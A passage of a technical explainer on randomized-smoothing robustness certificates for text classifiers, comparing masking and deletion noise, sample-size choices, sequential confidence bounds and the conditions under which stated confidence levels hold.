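Write μ_y for the lower bound on the leader's vote probability and μ_y′ for the upper bound on the runner-up's. Solving for r gives the certified radius in CERT-ED:

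r = ⌊ log_{p_del}( (2 + μ_y′ − μ_y) / 2 ) ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Suppose deletion with p_del = 0.9 had produced the same votes as masking in the running example. The separate bounds are 0.911 for Business and 0.068 for Sci/Tech, so the number inside the logarithm is 0.5785. The logarithm is 5.19, which rounds down to a certified radius of 5.

The radius of 5 for deletion is one more than for masking because deletion treats each word independently, not because it uses edit distance. Masking keeps exactly four words and hides five given words with probability 0.573, while deletion removes all five with probability 0.9^5, or 0.590. Masking each word independently with probability 0.9 would also give a radius of 5 from the same votes, although only for substitutions.

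What deletion adds is protection when the length changes. Huang and colleagues prove separate bounds for added and missing words, which involve different calculations.

If the attacked text has r extra words, the noise deletes all of them with probability p_del^r. The copy then has the same distribution as a copy of the original, so the leader keeps its usual lead. In the remaining cases, every vote might go to the runner-up. The label is safe if

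p_del^r × lead > 1 − p_del^r

With a lead of 0.843, this allows up to five added words.

If the attacked text is missing r words, the noise deletes the same words from the original with probability p_del^r, and the resulting copies match those of the shorter text. The user needs the leader to be ahead among these matching copies. In the worst case, every other copy of the original voted for the leader, so the condition is

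lead > 1 − p_del^r

In the running example, this holds for up to 17 missing words. Shortening a text is easier to certify because every copy of the shorter text is also a possible copy of the longer one.

The direction of the change matters when the user receives a text that an attacker may already have altered. If a spammer has only added words to a message, the original is shorter than the one the user receives. With the same votes and deletion rate as above, the user could certify that adding up to 17 words had not changed the label. If the spammer had only removed words, the limit would be five.

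Huang and colleagues show that substitutions are the worst case for their bound when an attacker can mix insertions, deletions and substitutions, so the radius of 5 covers any combination of five such edits. For example, it covers removing the first word of the news item and adding another at the end, which the masking certificate doesn't.

### How the masking and deletion certificates compare

A radius of 5 in edit distance covers more texts than a radius of 5 in Hamming distance, so the two radii are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues instead compare the number of texts within each radius, which they call the certified cardinality, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 words. For masking they calculate this number exactly, and for deletion they use a lower bound, which they estimate is about ten times too small.

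They compared the two methods on the full test sets of the same five collections, at 95% confidence. The table gives medians at the noise rate they selected for each collection.

| Collection | Noise rate | Masking radius | Deletion radius | Texts covered by masking | Texts covered by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 2 | 2 | 10^12.25 | 10^12.65 |
| IMDB | 90% | 2 | 2 | 10^14.02 | 10^14.49 |
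| Spam-assassin | 90% | 6 | 6 | 10^37.49 | 10^38.66 |
| LUN | 90% | 6 | 6 | 10^34.51 | 10^37.94 |
| SatNews | 95% | 7 | 8 | 10^47.09 | 10^54.76 |

Deletion covers more texts in every row, but the radii are equal in four of the five. On Spam-assassin and LUN, both methods reach six changes, the most that a 90% noise rate can certify even with a unanimous vote, so the equal radii there don't show that the methods are equally strong.

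The comparison also depends on the noise rate. On AG News with 90% noise, masking has a median radius of 4 and deletion 3, and masking covers about 18,000 times as many texts. On Spam-assassin with 95% noise, the medians are 11 for masking and 10 for deletion, and the two methods cover almost the same number of texts. Deletion's advantage therefore seems real on the longest texts but is less consistent than it appears in the table.

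Counting texts can also make small differences look enormous. On SatNews, Huang and colleagues find that deletion covers up to 10^10 times as many texts at the same certified accuracy. For a 385-word text with a radius of 8, allowing one more substitution multiplies the count by about two million, so a factor of 10^10 corresponds to fewer than two extra substitutions.

A method can resist attacks that its certificate does not cover. Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each collection with Clare and BAE-I, two programs that can insert words. On AG News, accuracy under Clare was 77.3% with masking and 67.9% with deletion. On IMDB, accuracy under BAE-I was 81.9% with masking and 71.1% with deletion. Masking was more accurate in both cases, even though it has no certificate against insertions.

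Huang and colleagues attribute this to speed. They stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. Deletion makes copies shorter and faster to classify, so the attack programs had time to try more changes. On AG News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries against deletion and 4,253 against masking. This may explain the result, but confirming it would require a test with equal numbers of queries. Against the three programs that substitute or misspell words, deletion did better on every collection, by up to 9.3 points.

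### Why Text-CRS does not give an edit-distance radius

Text-CRS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, provides separate certificates for substituting, reordering, inserting and deleting words. Huang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its certificates cover only part of the texts within a given edit distance.

An edit-distance radius of 1 must cover every insertion, deletion and substitution of one word, whatever the word and its position. Some of these edits exceed the limits that Text-CRS sets on movement and embeddings, so its edit-distance radius is zero for all but the shortest texts.

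The certificates of Text-CRS can still hold for a limited set of changes of one type, such as swaps for words with similar embeddings. But certified accuracy for such swaps is not comparable with certified accuracy for arbitrary edits.

### Adapting the deletion rate to the length of the text

CERT-ED deletes words at the same rate from every text in a collection. At a 90% deletion rate, an average AG News text keeps about four words and an average SatNews article about 38. The short text may lose too much of its meaning, while the long one could probably tolerate more deletion and so reach a higher radius.

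AdaptDel instead makes the deletion rate depend on the text's length, which could let it certify more substitutions in longer texts. For example, if it kept ten words on average, a 40-word text would have a deletion rate of 75%, and a unanimous vote could certify at most two substitutions. A 385-word text would have a rate of 97.4%, and the limit would be 26.

Substitutions don't change the text's length, so the argument for a fixed deletion rate still applies to them. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they slightly change the deletion rate for every other word. If an attacker adds a word and the noise deletes it, the remaining copy still doesn't have the same distribution as a copy of the original. A valid certificate has to account for this difference, and AdaptDel extends the proof to variable rates.

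The AdaptDel paper reports that the median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier certificates. For texts as long as those in SatNews, each extra edit adds about six orders of magnitude, so the full increase would correspond to roughly five more edits.

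## How many samples are needed

In the running example, 5,000 copies gave a certified radius of 4. Whether more copies would raise the radius, or fewer would have been enough, depends mostly on how close the vote probability is to the value required for the next radius.

### When every vote agrees

The best result a user can get is a unanimous vote. If a label has vote probability p, all n copies vote for it with probability p^n. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which this probability equals α, so

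L = α^(1/n)

For large n this is about 1 − 3/n at α = 0.05 and 1 − 6.9/n at α = 0.001.

With Gaussian noise on images, the certified radius goes to infinity as the vote probability approaches 1. But the lower confidence bound on that probability approaches 1 slowly as the number of samples increases, so the radius also grows slowly. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of four standard deviations of the noise takes about 100,000 unanimous votes at 99.9% confidence. This estimate is rough, since their formula gives 3.8 standard deviations for 100,000 votes, and reaching four takes about 218,000.

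The table compares this with the 40-word news item, where the user keeps four words and masks the rest. Every copy votes for the same label, and α is 0.001.

| Copies | Lower bound | Gaussian radius (standard deviations) | Masking radius (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35 | 6 |

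The masking radius cannot exceed six word changes, because seven can affect more than half of the copies. At α = 0.05, 40 unanimous votes are enough to certify five word changes and 401 are enough to certify six. Sampling more copies than that does not increase the radius.

Only heavier noise raises this limit. For deletion, the limit is the largest r for which p_del^r exceeds one half. The next table compares it with the median radius that Huang and colleagues computed on Spam-assassin from 4,000 copies per message.

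| Deletion rate | Highest possible radius | Median radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 98.49% |
| 80% | 3 | 3 | 97.81% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.81% |
| 95% | 13 | 10 | 97.81% |
| 99% | 68 | 25 | 84.19% |

Up to a rate of 90%, the typical message reaches the limit, so a larger sample could not have raised the median. At 99%, the median is far below the limit, presumably because an average message keeps only two or three of its 228 words and the base classifier f labels many of the copies differently. The sample size is not the reason, since about 600 unanimous votes would have been enough to certify 68 edits.

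### Why more copies may not raise the radius

Suppose Business gets 92% of the votes at every sample size. The table shows the radius at α = 0.05, first when the user bounds the rivals by subtraction and then when each label gets its own bound.

| Copies | Lower bound for Business | Radius by subtraction | Lead by separate bounds | Radius by separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.860 | 4 | 0.701 | 3 |
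| 1,000 | 0.904 | 4 | 0.820 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 0.913 | 4 | 0.843 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.919 | 4 | 0.856 | 5 |

When the radius is calculated by subtraction and the vote share is 92%, 100 copies certify as many word changes as 100,000. A radius of 4 requires a vote probability above 0.855, which 100 copies are enough to establish. A radius of 5 requires a probability above 0.927, which this vote share cannot establish at any sample size.

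Separate bounds let the user certify the fifth word with about 38,000 copies, because the observed lead of 0.86 is just above the 0.854 that a radius of 5 requires. With only 100 copies, separate bounds give a lower radius than subtraction, because dividing α among four labels loosens the bounds more when the sample is small.

A rough formula shows how the distance to a threshold determines the sample size. If the vote share is s and the required vote probability is t, the user needs about

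n = z² × t(1 − t) / (s − t)²

copies, where z is 1.645 at α = 0.05 and 3.09 at α = 0.001. To certify five words by subtraction, a vote share of 95% needs about 370 copies, one of 94% about 1,100, and one of 93% about 21,000. Halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the sample.

These figures assume that the sample's vote share equals the vote probability. In half of all runs the share will be lower, and the user won't get the certificate. Getting it in 95% of runs takes about four times as many copies.

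Most published experiments fix α and n, and the rate of missed certificates follows from those choices. Václav Voráček argues in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that this is often wasteful. If the vote probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the vote share in a sample of 1,000 has only about a 2 in a billion chance of falling on the wrong side of the threshold. The usual 100,000 copies are far more than such a case needs, but they may be too few for an input whose vote probability is close to the threshold.

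### Classifying every copy

A text has a finite number of masked copies, so for a short text a user can classify every copy and compute the vote probabilities exactly, without sampling. Zeng and colleagues call this exact computation impossible, and Wang and colleagues, in CluCERT, call listing all the masks "computationally infeasible", but this is true only of long texts.

The table gives the number of copies when the user masks 90% of the words. The times are based on 0.79 milliseconds per copy, the average that Huang and colleagues measured for masking on AG News with a single A100 graphics processor.

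| Words in the text | Possible copies | Time to classify all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.2 seconds |
| 30 | 4,060 | 3 seconds |
| 40 | 91,390 | 73 seconds |
| 50 | 2,118,760 | 28 minutes |
| 60 | 50,063,860 | 11 hours |

A text of up to 32 words has fewer than 5,000 copies, so classifying all of them takes less computation than classifying RanMASK's usual sample. Many AG News items are this short. When Huang and colleagues sorted the collection into four groups by length, the shortest group averaged 27 words, and a text of that length has 2,925 copies. Even the 40-word item has fewer copies than the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues draw for each image.

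Deletion is harder to enumerate because a text of h words has 2^h deletion patterns. Testing every pattern takes fewer than 5,000 runs only if the text has at most 12 words, and the user must weight each pattern by its probability.

Once the user has classified every copy, the vote probabilities are exact, and the label and radius hold with certainty instead of with 95% or 99.9% confidence. This requires f to give the same copy the same label every time. A large language model that generates text by random sampling may label the same copy differently from run to run.

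In the running example, complete enumeration could settle whether the label withstands a fifth word change, since a lead of 0.86 is enough if it is exact. The user could also check every set of five positions from the stored labels, with no allowance for sampling error and no further runs of f. For each set, the attack could affect 42.7% of all copies. Among the copies that hide all five positions, the lead of Business over each rival must therefore exceed 0.427, measured as a fraction of all copies. Averaged over all the sets, the lead over Sci/Tech would be 0.86 × 0.573, or 0.493, which is above 0.427, though some sets may fall short.

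A cheaper option is to draw a sample without replacement, so that no copy occurs twice. The vote count then has a hypergeometric distribution, and its standard deviation is smaller than the binomial one by the factor

√( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

where N is the number of possible copies. For 5,000 of the 91,390 copies, this factor is 0.972, so the bound for Business would rise by only about 0.0002. At 50,000 copies it is 0.67, but by then the user might as well classify the rest. Sampling without replacement therefore pays only for texts that the user could almost afford to enumerate.

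Users who sample with replacement can still save some runs by storing each copy's label and counting it again whenever that copy is redrawn.

### Why repeated checks break the confidence level

Enumeration is impractical for most texts. A user could use fewer copies by checking the bound during sampling and stopping once it is high enough, but with an ordinary confidence bound, this makes false certificates more common.

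If a text's vote probability is exactly at the threshold, any certificate for it is false. A single test at α = 0.05 produces a false certificate in up to 5% of runs. If the user draws a fresh sample after each failure, up to ten samples in total, the probability of a false certificate rises to as much as 40%, since 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

Adding copies to the same sample is less harmful, because successive checks share most of their votes. Checking after 2,500 copies and again after 5,000 raises the chance of a false certificate from 5% to about 8%. The chance keeps growing with more checks, and a user who never stops checking will eventually issue a false certificate, because the vote share's fluctuations, measured in standard deviations, grow without limit.

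Voráček points out that a sample size fixed in advance can be too large or too small. The first ten copies may already show that certification is hopeless, yet the user still draws the other 99,990. Or all 100,000 may fall just short of what certification requires, and the user can't add more because the first test has used up all of α.

One solution is to plan a few checks and divide α among them. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples. With four stages, each test may fail with probability α/4, which keeps the total failure probability within α. The procedure can also abstain early if a stage's votes indicate that the input probably won't reach the required vote probability. Only inputs with a vote probability close to the threshold go on to the larger stages.

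For the news item, the user might ask whether the label withstands four word changes. At α = 0.05, each stage has a failure probability of 0.0125. With 92 Business votes out of 100, the lower bound is 0.837, which is below the required 0.855. With 920 out of 1,000, the bound is 0.899, which is high enough for the user to stop sampling.

### Confidence sequences

The staged method needs a fixed list of sample sizes, and it abstains if the last one is too small. A confidence sequence removes this restriction by giving a bound after every copy. With probability at least 1 − α, all the bounds are true at once, so the user can check the current bound at any time and stop sampling for any reason.

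Voráček describes two ways to construct one. The first recomputes the bound only when the sample has doubled, after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on. The k-th check has a failure probability of

α_k = α / ( k(k + 1) )

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these probabilities add up to at most α, however many checks the user makes. Between checks, the last bound remains valid. For the news item with a 92% vote share, this method would usually certify four word changes by the ninth check, which uses 512 copies.

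Dividing α among checks after every copy would widen the bounds by a factor that grows with log t, where t is the number of copies. Doubling the sample between checks reduces this growth to log log t, the slowest possible. In his experiments, Voráček increased the sample by 10% between checks instead.

The second construction uses an imaginary betting game. To test whether the vote probability of Business could be p, the user starts with a wealth of 1 and bets all of it on each copy, splitting the stake between "Business" and "another label". A correct bet on Business pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet on another label pays 1/(1 − p) times. If q is the fraction staked on Business, a Business vote multiplies the wealth by q/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is the true vote probability, the average multiplier is

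p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1

so the game is fair whatever the user stakes. Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games, limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to α. The user can therefore reject p as soon as the wealth reaches 20 at α = 0.05, or 1,000 at α = 0.001.

To make the wealth grow quickly when p is wrong, the user sets q close to the vote share so far. After t copies with H votes for Business, Voráček uses

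q = (H + 1/2) / (t + 1)

The added half prevents the user from staking everything on Business after a few unanimous votes and losing it all on the next vote. The stakes do not depend on p, so the user can play the game once and compute the wealth for every p from the same votes.

If the vote share stays at 92%, this method needs about 310 copies to reject a vote probability of 0.855 and so certify four word changes. It needs about 23,000 copies to establish that the vote probability for Business is below the 0.927 required for five changes. The second number is over seventy times larger because 0.92 is much closer to 0.927 than to 0.855.

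Voráček compared both constructions with the staged method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, using two separately trained image classifiers. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image was robust to pixel changes within a given radius.

| Classifier | Radius | Staged | Growing checks | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
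| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| First | 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Second | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Second | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Second | 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

Betting reduced the average number of samples by 73% in the best case and 17% in the worst. The reduction depends on how many images have vote probabilities near the threshold, so it would probably vary just as much between text datasets.

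### Choosing a sample size for each input

In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) use a small pilot sample to choose the sample size. They draw 1% of the maximum, for example 1,000 copies out of 100,000, and use it to compute a range for the vote probability. They then look up the smallest sample size that keeps the expected loss of certified radius below a limit such as 0.05, compared with using all 100,000 copies.

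On 500 ImageNet photos, this reduced the total time from 962 to 250 minutes, with an average certified radius of 0.958. Using the same number of samples for every photo, with the same total computation, gave an average radius of 0.917.

The gain comes from drawing more samples for nearly unanimous votes, because the Gaussian radius rises steeply as the vote probability approaches 1. The best allocation is different for masked text, because a nearly unanimous vote on the 40-word item soon reaches the maximum of 6, and more copies are useful only for texts just above one of the thresholds. A user would have to recompute the lookup table for word changes.

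The procedure also has a statistical weakness. It uses the pilot votes to decide how many more copies to draw, then includes the same votes in the final bound. The final count is therefore not binomial, and the stated confidence level is not strictly guaranteed. Voráček calls the method heuristic. The user could fix this by discarding the pilot votes and computing the bound from fresh copies only, which would add at most 1,000 copies per input in this example.

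All three papers on adaptive sampling report savings only for images. Their statistical arguments should also apply to text, because they depend only on the votes. The size of the savings for a text classifier is still unknown, since it depends on how the classifier's vote probabilities are distributed around the thresholds.

### What the votes cost

A user who wants only a label may need very few copies. If 15 copies split 14 to 1, PREDICT returns the leading label at α = 0.001. Certification takes most of the computation. RanMASK uses 6,000 copies per text in total, and CERT-ED and SAFER use 5,000 each.

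Running time depends on the number and length of the copies, so deletion, which shortens them, has an advantage over masking. Huang and colleagues timed both methods with 5,000 copies per text and 90% noise.

| Collection | Masking, seconds per text | Deletion, seconds per text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| IMDB | 13.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Spam-assassin | 13.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
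| LUN | 14.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| SatNews | 17.8 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

Deletion is about three times faster on average, but less than twice as fast on short news items, which have fewer words to remove. Certifying all five collections took an estimated 250 hours of A100 time. Huang and colleagues used only 100 copies per prediction in the attack experiments, but these still took about 200 days of A100 time because every change an attack program tries requires a new prediction.

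These timings are for RoBERTa, which is small by current standards. If the base classifier is a large language model, every copy requires a separate call. In CluCERT, Wang and colleagues fill the blanks without a language model, but they still have to run one on every copy that remains after clustering.

If a provider charges $1 per million tokens and each call uses 100 tokens of instructions and text, certifying one news item with 5,000 copies costs 50 cents. Certifying all 7,600 items in the AG News test set costs $3,800. If each call takes half a second and the provider allows 50 calls at once, one item takes 50 seconds. That may be acceptable for auditing a few hundred texts, but hardly for filtering email as it arrives.

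Early stopping would make the largest difference here. At the same price, certifying four word changes with the betting method takes 310 copies and costs about three cents.

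## When the stated confidence level holds

The 95% confidence in the news item's certified radius comes from a proof, and a working system can easily break the proof's conditions. There are four:

1. The random draws are independent of one another and of the text.
2. The base classifier f gives a particular copy each label with the same probabilities at every call, and no call affects another.
3. The user fixes α, the noise distribution and the rule for when to stop sampling before seeing any votes.
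4. The radius formula contains only exact quantities and bounds whose errors α covers. RanMASK breaks this condition by estimating β without bounding the error.

### Independent copies

A computer's random numbers come from a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same masks for texts of the same length, so reusing a seed can easily lead to counting one draw many times.

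Suppose a user divides the 5,000 copies of the news item among ten processors that all start from the same seed. The user then has 500 draws, each counted ten times, but computes the Clopper–Pearson bound as if there were 5,000. With a vote probability of 0.92 and α = 0.05, the bound is too high in nearly 30% of runs, and the user can't detect the mistake from the vote counts. Using one seed for both the selection sample and the estimation sample reintroduces selection bias, because the estimation sample then begins with the selection copies.

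Reusing masks across texts is less harmful. A user could draw 5,000 masks once and apply them to every 40-word text. Each certificate would still hold at its stated confidence level, but errors would tend to occur together, since masks that lead to an error on one news item may also do so on similar ones. Cohen and colleagues' correction for certified accuracy assumes independent errors, so it would no longer apply.

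The confidence level 1 − α applies when whoever chose the text did not know the random draws. An attacker who knows the masks or the seed can try many altered texts offline and submit one whose masked copies give the wrong result. If 1 in 20 altered texts has this property, an attacker who tries 60 will find at least one about 95% of the time. The seed should therefore be secret and new for each text.

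The random number generator also has to be sound. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that, for images with Gaussian noise, tampered randomness can make certificates false while still passing standard randomness tests.

### A base classifier may be random but must not change

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a large language model picks its words. Random answers do not rule a model out as a base classifier, because Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for "any deterministic or random function" f.

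The argument for word changes also holds when f's answer to a given copy is random. The vote probability of Business is then the chance that f answers Business, averaged over all copies. If a mask hides every altered word, the original and the attacked text give the same copy, so f has the same chance of answering Business on both. The limit q on how far an attack can shift the votes is therefore unchanged. The votes are still binomial if the calls to f are independent.

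Randomness in f can shrink the radius. If a language model has a 90% chance of answering Business on each copy of the news item, the vote probability is 0.90 and the radius is four word changes. If the user always takes the model's most likely answer, the vote is unanimous and the radius is six.

Reusing stored answers from f preserves the stated confidence level if f is deterministic, but may not if f is random. A 20-word text with two words kept has 190 masked copies, so 5,000 draws repeat each copy about 26 times on average. Suppose f has a 60% chance of answering Business on every copy, and the user stores the first answer for each copy and reuses it at every repeat. The 5,000 votes then contain only 190 independent answers. At α = 0.05, the bound on the vote probability would be too high in more than a third of runs.

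If a user saves money by putting 50 masked copies into one prompt and asking for 50 labels, the label for one copy may depend on the other 49. With 90% of the words masked, a given word is visible in at least one of the 50 copies 99.5% of the time. One altered word could therefore influence all 50 labels in almost every prompt, so the smoothing argument can no longer certify robustness to even a single word change. A conversation that keeps earlier copies in the model's context has the same flaw.

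Condition 2 also fails if the provider updates the model during sampling. Suppose the old version has a vote probability of 0.99 for Business and the new one 0.85, and each labels half of the copies. The vote share will be close to 0.92, and the user will certify four word changes. But four changes require a vote probability above 0.855, so the new version, which will label all future texts, supports only three. A certificate applies to only one version of f, so users of a commercial model need to certify again after each update unless the provider lets them fix the version.

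### Choosing the noise before the vote

A user might try masking 80%, 90% and 95% of the words in each text and keep the rate that gives the largest radius. With a fresh sample for each rate and α = 0.05, the chance that at least one of the three bounds is false can reach 14%. Dividing α by three for each bound keeps that chance at or below 5%.

The second problem remains, because the masking rate still depends on the text. Suppose the user picks 90% for the original news item. The certificate then covers a smoothed classifier that always masks 90% of the words. After an attacker changes two words, the same search might pick 80%, and the user's label would then come from a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate does not cover. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by making the noise level a fixed setting of the smoothed classifier, the same for every input.

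The rate may vary with the text only if the proof accounts for the variation, as AdaptDel's proof does for length. If a language model filters the copies, the proof must account for that too, since the filter depends on the text.

The simplest solution is to choose one rate for the whole system using separate texts. Zeng and colleagues did this for IMDB by tuning the masking rate on a validation set. Huang and colleagues highlight the best of three rates for each collection based on results for the full test set. Each choice depends on thousands of texts, so the votes on any one text hardly affect it, and the individual certificates are probably sound.

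### One certificate and a thousand

The failure probability α applies to each text separately. If a user certifies 1,000 texts at α = 0.05, as in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, up to 50 certificates may be false on average. For the 500 ImageNet photos that Cohen and colleagues certified at α = 0.001, the average is at most 0.5, but the chance of at least one false certificate can still be as high as 39%.

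These are upper limits, and the true numbers are probably much lower, because a lower bound can be slightly too high without changing the radius. If the vote probability in the running example is exactly 0.92, the user would report a radius of 5 instead of 4 only if the bound were above 0.927, which happens in fewer than one run in 2,000.

A user who needs all certificates to be true at once, perhaps for a compliance report on 1,000 texts, can divide α by the number of texts. With α = 0.05, the user certifies each text at 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. By the union bound, the chance that any of the 1,000 certificates is false is then at most 5%, even if the texts share masks.

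This makes little practical difference. For the news item, the lower bound falls from 0.913 to 0.904, but the radius stays at 4. A text with a unanimous vote needs 1,325 copies instead of 401 to reach a radius of 6, which is still far fewer than the usual 5,000.

When a service runs indefinitely, the number of texts it will certify isn't known in advance. It can allow the k-th text a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), the same schedule that works for repeated checks during sampling. The failure probability for the thousandth text is then about 5 × 10^(−8), and 4,600 Business votes out of 5,000 still give a lower bound of about 0.898, which is enough to certify the result against four word changes.

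The same reasoning applies to a user who certifies many texts and publishes only the strongest certificate. The failure probability has to account for every attempt, published or not.

Attackers can repeat queries too. Suppose a spam filter uses PREDICT at α = 0.001, and a spammer has found a message whose two vote probabilities are almost equal, with "Spam" slightly ahead. PREDICT will nearly always abstain, but it can return "Not spam" about once in 2,000 queries. If the spammer sends the message 1,000 times, the chance that at least one copy gets the wrong label is about 39%.

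The filter could store its first answer and return it whenever the same message arrives, but the spammer can change one word and get a new random sample. A more reliable defence is to divide α among all the queries the filter expects. To keep the chance of any wrong label below 5% over a million queries, PREDICT would need about 59% of 1,000 votes for the leading label, compared with about 55% at α = 0.001. The filter will abstain more often because of this higher threshold. The 5% limit holds even if the spammer plans each message after seeing the earlier answers, provided that every query gets fresh random copies.

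### The label a user receives for an altered text

A certificate describes the smoothed classifier g, which users can only approximate by sampling. When an altered text arrives, the user has to draw new random copies of it and count new votes, and this second vote has its own sampling error.

A certificate at α = 0.05 covers every altered text within the radius at once, and its 5% failure probability doesn't grow with the number of such texts, because the user sampled only the original. PREDICT's failure probability applies to each query separately. For one altered text, the chance that PREDICT returns a label that contradicts the certificate is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. With PREDICT at α = 0.001, this bound is 5.1%.

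PREDICT may also abstain, and the certificate does not prevent this. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just inside the certified radius and still push the leading label's vote probability down to slightly above one half, with the runner-up's slightly below it. The label under g stays the same, but PREDICT will abstain at a high rate.

In the running example, Business keeps a vote probability of at least 0.558 after four word changes. In the worst case, that probability is exactly 0.558 and a single rival has the remaining 0.442. The table shows what happens when the user samples the altered text in this worst case. The third column is for a plain vote without a test, as in RanMASK, with a coin toss to settle ties.

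| Copies of the altered text | PREDICT abstains (α = 0.001) | Plain vote returns the rival | Changes after which PREDICT still answers in 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 12% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 36% | 0.01% | 3 |
| 5,000 | less than 0.001% | almost never | 4 |

With 100 copies, an attacker who changes four words can make PREDICT abstain almost every time, although the certified radius is 4. The plain vote always gives an answer, but it contradicts the certificate in about one run in eight. Using 5,000 copies solves both problems in this example.

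More copies do not always prevent abstention. If Business started with a vote probability of 0.856, barely above the 0.855 needed for four changes, an attack could reduce it to 0.501. PREDICT would then abstain in 99.9% of runs even with 5,000 copies.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest proving a variant of their theorem that certifies a margin, so that within the radius the leading label stays ahead by a chosen amount instead of merely staying ahead. For masked text, the change to the formula is simple. If the user wants a lead of at least m after d word changes, the condition becomes

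L − Δ(d) > (1 + m)/2

where L is the lower bound on the leading label's vote probability. Setting m to zero gives the ordinary certificate. The user chooses m to suit the number of copies that the deployed system will draw. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, a lead of about 0.18 lets PREDICT answer in 99% of runs.

The last column of the table gives the resulting radii for the news item. These are more useful for a system that has to return a label. If a filter votes with 100 copies, its stated radius should be 1, however many copies its owner used for the certificate.

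Cohen and colleagues measured low abstention rates on ordinary ImageNet photos, but those rates are weak evidence about this risk because an attacker looks for inputs on which the vote is close.

### Certificates for texts that may already be altered

So far, the user has certified the original text against edits an attacker might make. In deployment, the user often has only the received text. Huang and colleagues define their certificate for this case. Given a received text x, it certifies that g assigns the same label to every text that an attacker could have turned into x with at most r edits.

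Suppose a filter labels an incoming message "Not spam" with a certified radius of 3. At the stated confidence, either g would also have labelled the original "Not spam", or the attacker made more than three edits. The user can't determine from the certificate which is true. A spammer who rewrites half of the message may produce a text that g labels "Not spam" by a wide margin. The certificate for that text is valid, so a large radius is not evidence that a text is unaltered.

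An attack can also reduce the radius without changing the label. The original news item has a certified radius of 4, so its label is still Business after an attacker changes three words, but the vote probability of Business may fall to 0.636. A user who receives the altered text and draws 5,000 copies can then certify a radius of only 1. The original is three changes away, outside this radius, and the user has seen neither it nor its certificate. The user therefore cannot rule out that the attack changed the label.

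Researchers usually measure certified accuracy on clean test texts. It measures how many labels would survive an attack of a given size, but not how often a user who receives an attacked text could confirm that its label had survived. This distinction matters when someone quotes certified accuracy as the protection a system offers.

### Attack tests with 100 votes

Zeng et al. and Huang et al. used only 100 copies per prediction in their attack tests, so they were testing a noisy sampled vote. Their results can differ from g's behaviour in either direction.

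The noise can make an attack look more successful than it is. Once a program has reduced the vote probability of Business to 0.558, each further prediction from 100 copies has a 12% chance of putting the rival ahead. In ten more attempts on equally close texts, this would happen at least once about 72% of the time. The program would then stop and record a success, although g still labels all these texts Business.

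Noise can also keep an attacker from finding an attack that really works. Suppose an attack program searches for the words that matter most, and replacing one of them lowers the vote probability from 0.92 to 0.90. Two vote shares from 100 copies each typically differ by about 0.04 through chance alone, so the measured share would rise or stay the same in roughly a third of the program's tests. The program may then target the wrong words. An attacker who can run 5,000 copies per query, or who has a copy of f, would have a much clearer signal. This problem adds to the one Zeng and colleagues identified, that votes conceal small changes in f's scores.

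Which effect is larger probably depends on the text and the program, and the published accuracies do not separate the two effects. Limits on the attacks add to the uncertainty. Huang and colleagues limited every attack to ten minutes and also stopped Clare after 10,000 queries. On SatNews, every Clare attack on a smoothed classifier ran out of time, so the reported accuracies under attack, 91.2% for masking and 93.2% for deletion, are the accuracies on unaltered texts.

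Transfer attacks avoid the noisy search. Huang and colleagues generated altered texts that fooled an unsmoothed classifier, then tested the smoothed classifiers on them. Deletion did better than masking in 18 of 25 comparisons. But these attacks are not adapted to the smoothed classifier, so withstanding them is weak evidence that it would withstand attacks that are.

A better test would check each apparent success on a large fresh sample, for example 10,000 copies of the altered text, and count it only if PREDICT returns a different label. This would remove successes due to chance in the sampling, but it would not find attacks the program had missed.

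Such a test can also measure how conservative the certificates are. Cohen and colleagues searched beyond the certified radius for altered ImageNet photos that changed the classifier's prediction. They found them for 17% of photos at 1.5 times the radius and 53% at twice the radius. So the certificates were conservative, but for about half of the photos the true limit was less than twice the certified radius.

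Confirmed label changes inside the certified radius should be very rare. If a user attacks 1,000 texts certified at α = 0.001 and confirms 20 such changes, chance is not a plausible explanation. The user should check for a repeated seed, a model update or an error in the radius formula.
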